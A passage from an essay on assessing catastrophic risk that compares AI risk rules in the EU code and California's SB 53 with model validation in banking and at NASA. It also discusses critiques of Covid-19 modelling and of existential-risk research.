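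The code requires companies to use "state-of-the-art" methods but doesn't specify them, and the estimate can be a probability distribution, a score, a coloured matrix or a description in words. Each company also writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies could study the same danger, report their estimates in different formats, compare them with different limits and both comply. This flexibility is understandable when the methods are so new, and a rule requiring exact probabilities would probably lead companies to invent them. But it means regulators can't compare the estimates with a fixed limit, as aviation regulators can.

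California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is more precise about severity. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an AI model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than \$1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the AI carries out without meaningful human oversight, or an AI that escapes its developer's or user's control. The largest developers must publish a framework for assessing these risks and send the state summaries of their assessments of models they use internally. The law doesn't specify how probable a risk must be to count as "material" or require anyone to calculate a probability.

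Fifty deaths is also a tiny fraction of the deaths in a global catastrophe. The low threshold makes sense for a law because smaller incidents are more likely and can give warning of larger ones. But a company can comply by assessing incidents of that size while saying almost nothing about the chance that one grows into something far worse.

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and under the AI Act's timetable the European Commission could enforce the duties on general-purpose models from August. Neither law sets a numerical limit on catastrophic risk, so AI companies largely write their own requirements.

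### How banks and engineers check models

In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance to banks on "model risk", which includes losses from faulty models and from sound models used for the wrong purpose. The agencies expected each bank to keep an inventory of its models and to have people who hadn't built a model examine its theory, monitor its use and compare its forecasts with results. These reviewers needed the expertise to find mistakes, an incentive to look for them and enough influence to get them fixed.

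A bank can easily compare forecasts with results. Suppose a model predicts that trading losses will exceed a certain amount on one day in a hundred. The bank should then expect two or three such days in a year of 250 trading days. If the model is correct and the days are independent, ten or more would occur in only about one year in 4,000, so ten such days would give the bank strong evidence against its model within a year.

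Even so, the rules didn't prevent one of the best-known model failures in banking. In early 2012 JPMorgan Chase adopted a new risk model for a portfolio of credit derivatives. A spreadsheet divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the risk look smaller. The bank's reviewers approved the model under pressure from traders who wanted it quickly. The bank lost about \$6 billion on the portfolio that year, though the spreadsheet error was only one of the causes.

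Engineers use independent verification and validation, in which a separate team checks a system while others build it. The usual standard describes three kinds of independence: the checkers use their own methods, report to different managers and have a budget that the developers don't control. NASA has had a dedicated facility for this work since the 1990s.

Another NASA case shows why checking a model has to include asking where it applies. In 2003 a piece of foam struck the space shuttle *Columbia* during launch. Engineers estimated the damage with a model calibrated on pieces hundreds of times smaller. It predicted that the foam could have gone through the heat-resistant tiles, but the engineers discounted this because the model had overestimated damage in earlier tests. The foam had broken the leading edge of the wing, which was made of a different material, and the shuttle disintegrated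 on its return. NASA later introduced a standard that requires modellers to tell decision-makers how credible a model's results are, including whether they used the model outside the range in which it was tested.

Governments could copy much of this for models of catastrophe. They could keep a public inventory of the models they rely on, name an independent reviewer for each, and require a warning when someone uses a model beyond its tested range. They can't compare these models with results every year, as the bank does, and every model of a global catastrophe would carry the *Columbia* warning. Independent review is also harder to arrange for AI, because an outside evaluator whom the developer chooses and pays fails the budget test. The 2026 workshop on AI risk modelling also raised this problem.

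### Who chooses what a model counts

Independent reviewers can find a wrong number more easily than a missing outcome. Report 9 counted infections, hospital beds and deaths from Covid-19, but not lost schooling, lost jobs or deaths from other causes. It also had no information about people's income or occupation, so it couldn't show who would bear the burden. Ferguson and colleagues said they weren't considering ethics or economics, but still concluded that only suppression was viable. Winsberg and Harvard read this as a judgement that the missing outcomes mattered less.

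Winsberg and Harvard use "representational risk" to mean the risk that a choice about what to include in a model, or how to include it, makes the model inadequate for its purpose. This differs from inductive risk, because a model could predict Covid-19 deaths perfectly and still be inadequate for a government that also cares about schools.

They argue that values can also influence apparently technical choices. Imperial's researchers calculated the fatality rate in Hubei, where the outbreak began, by estimating infections there from tests on 689 people who had flown home from Wuhan. Six tested positive, and one more positive test would have cut every estimated fatality rate by a seventh. The researchers could instead have used data from the *Diamond Princess*, a cruise ship with an outbreak on board. The Hubei figures implied that 2.9% of infected people on the ship would die, but only 1.4%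 did, so using the ship's data might have halved the projected 510,000 deaths. A modeller who feared Covid deaths more than the harm from lockdowns would have had a reason to prefer the Hubei data.

That doesn't show values decided the matter, because the ship had few middle-aged people on board, which was a good scientific reason to prefer the larger dataset. An Imperial survey of antibodies in more than 100,000 English adults also later put the fatality rate at about 0.9%, the same as in Report 9.

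One remedy is for modellers to be open about their values, but Winsberg and Harvard doubt that this is enough. A reader who learns only that the modellers preferred to overestimate deaths can't judge whether she would have made the same choice. She would also need to know how strong that preference was, for instance how many lost years of schooling they thought one death was worth. In a model with over 900 parameters, modellers couldn't explain this for every choice even if they wanted to. Winsberg and Harvard therefore want members of the public to help build models that guide policy, though they admit that this could become a formality or be too technical for most people.

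Edeling's results suggest a way to make a citizens' panel more practical. If three of the 940 inputs account for most of the variation in deaths, the panel could concentrate on those three and on which outcomes to count. There wouldn't be time for this during an epidemic, so a government would have to convene the panel beforehand, using a model of a disease that hadn't appeared yet.

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) say that research on existential risk has been dominated by one outlook, which they call the "techno-utopian approach". It combines the hope of improving on human biology, the aim of maximising total wellbeing, and the view that effects on the far future matter most. Under its original definition of existential catastrophe, a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress counts as one. Cremer and Kemp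 think few people would agree. They also note that most of the researchers work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and that much of the money comes from a few very rich donors.

Cremer and Kemp accept that none of this shows the researchers are wrong. They propose separating the study of how likely extinction is from the study of which futures are worth having. The US law already does this to some extent, because it defines existential risk as human extinction and leaves out humanity's "potential". The separation makes the probabilities easier to compare, but it also excludes permanent tyranny and collapse without recovery, which many people would consider nearly as bad as extinction.

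Cremer and Kemp also criticise the field's tendency to study hazards one at a time and ask whether each could kill everyone. Specialists in natural disasters also examine how exposed and vulnerable people are, and whether the response could make things worse. For example, a moderate volcanic eruption near important infrastructure could do more damage than a larger one elsewhere. Scoring war and climate change separately would miss risks that involve both. Governments might one day cool the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere, and temperatures would rise rapidly if a war stopped the spraying.

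They say that such an assessment would be more accurate and harder to do. It would certainly be harder. Whether it would be more accurate depends on evidence about the extra links, and nobody has that evidence for a war that interrupts a cooling programme. Adding links can reveal a danger that a simpler list would miss, but it may not improve the estimate of how likely that danger is.

Cremer and Kemp's most distinctive concern is that studying extinction could itself cause harm. Governments have often used emergencies to take powers that they then kept. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that some future technologies might be controllable only with constant surveillance of everyone, and Cremer and Kemp worry that an aspiring dictator could find this argument useful. They want citizens' assemblies to approve major policies before governments adopt them. One reply is that waiting for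 approval may also do great harm, as the early weeks of Covid-19 showed, so an assembly would have to agree on emergency rules in advance.

Cremer and Kemp also claim that diverse groups make more accurate judgements, citing a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which varied problem-solvers outperform individually better ones. The mathematician Abigail Thompson has argued that the theorem is close to trivial and doesn't support conclusions about real groups. But the democratic case doesn't depend on the theorem, because citizens have a right to help decide how much freedom to give up for a given reduction in risk, whether or not they are good at estimating that risk. They have no similar authority over factual questions such as how long a virus takes to become infectious, which should be settled by measurement.
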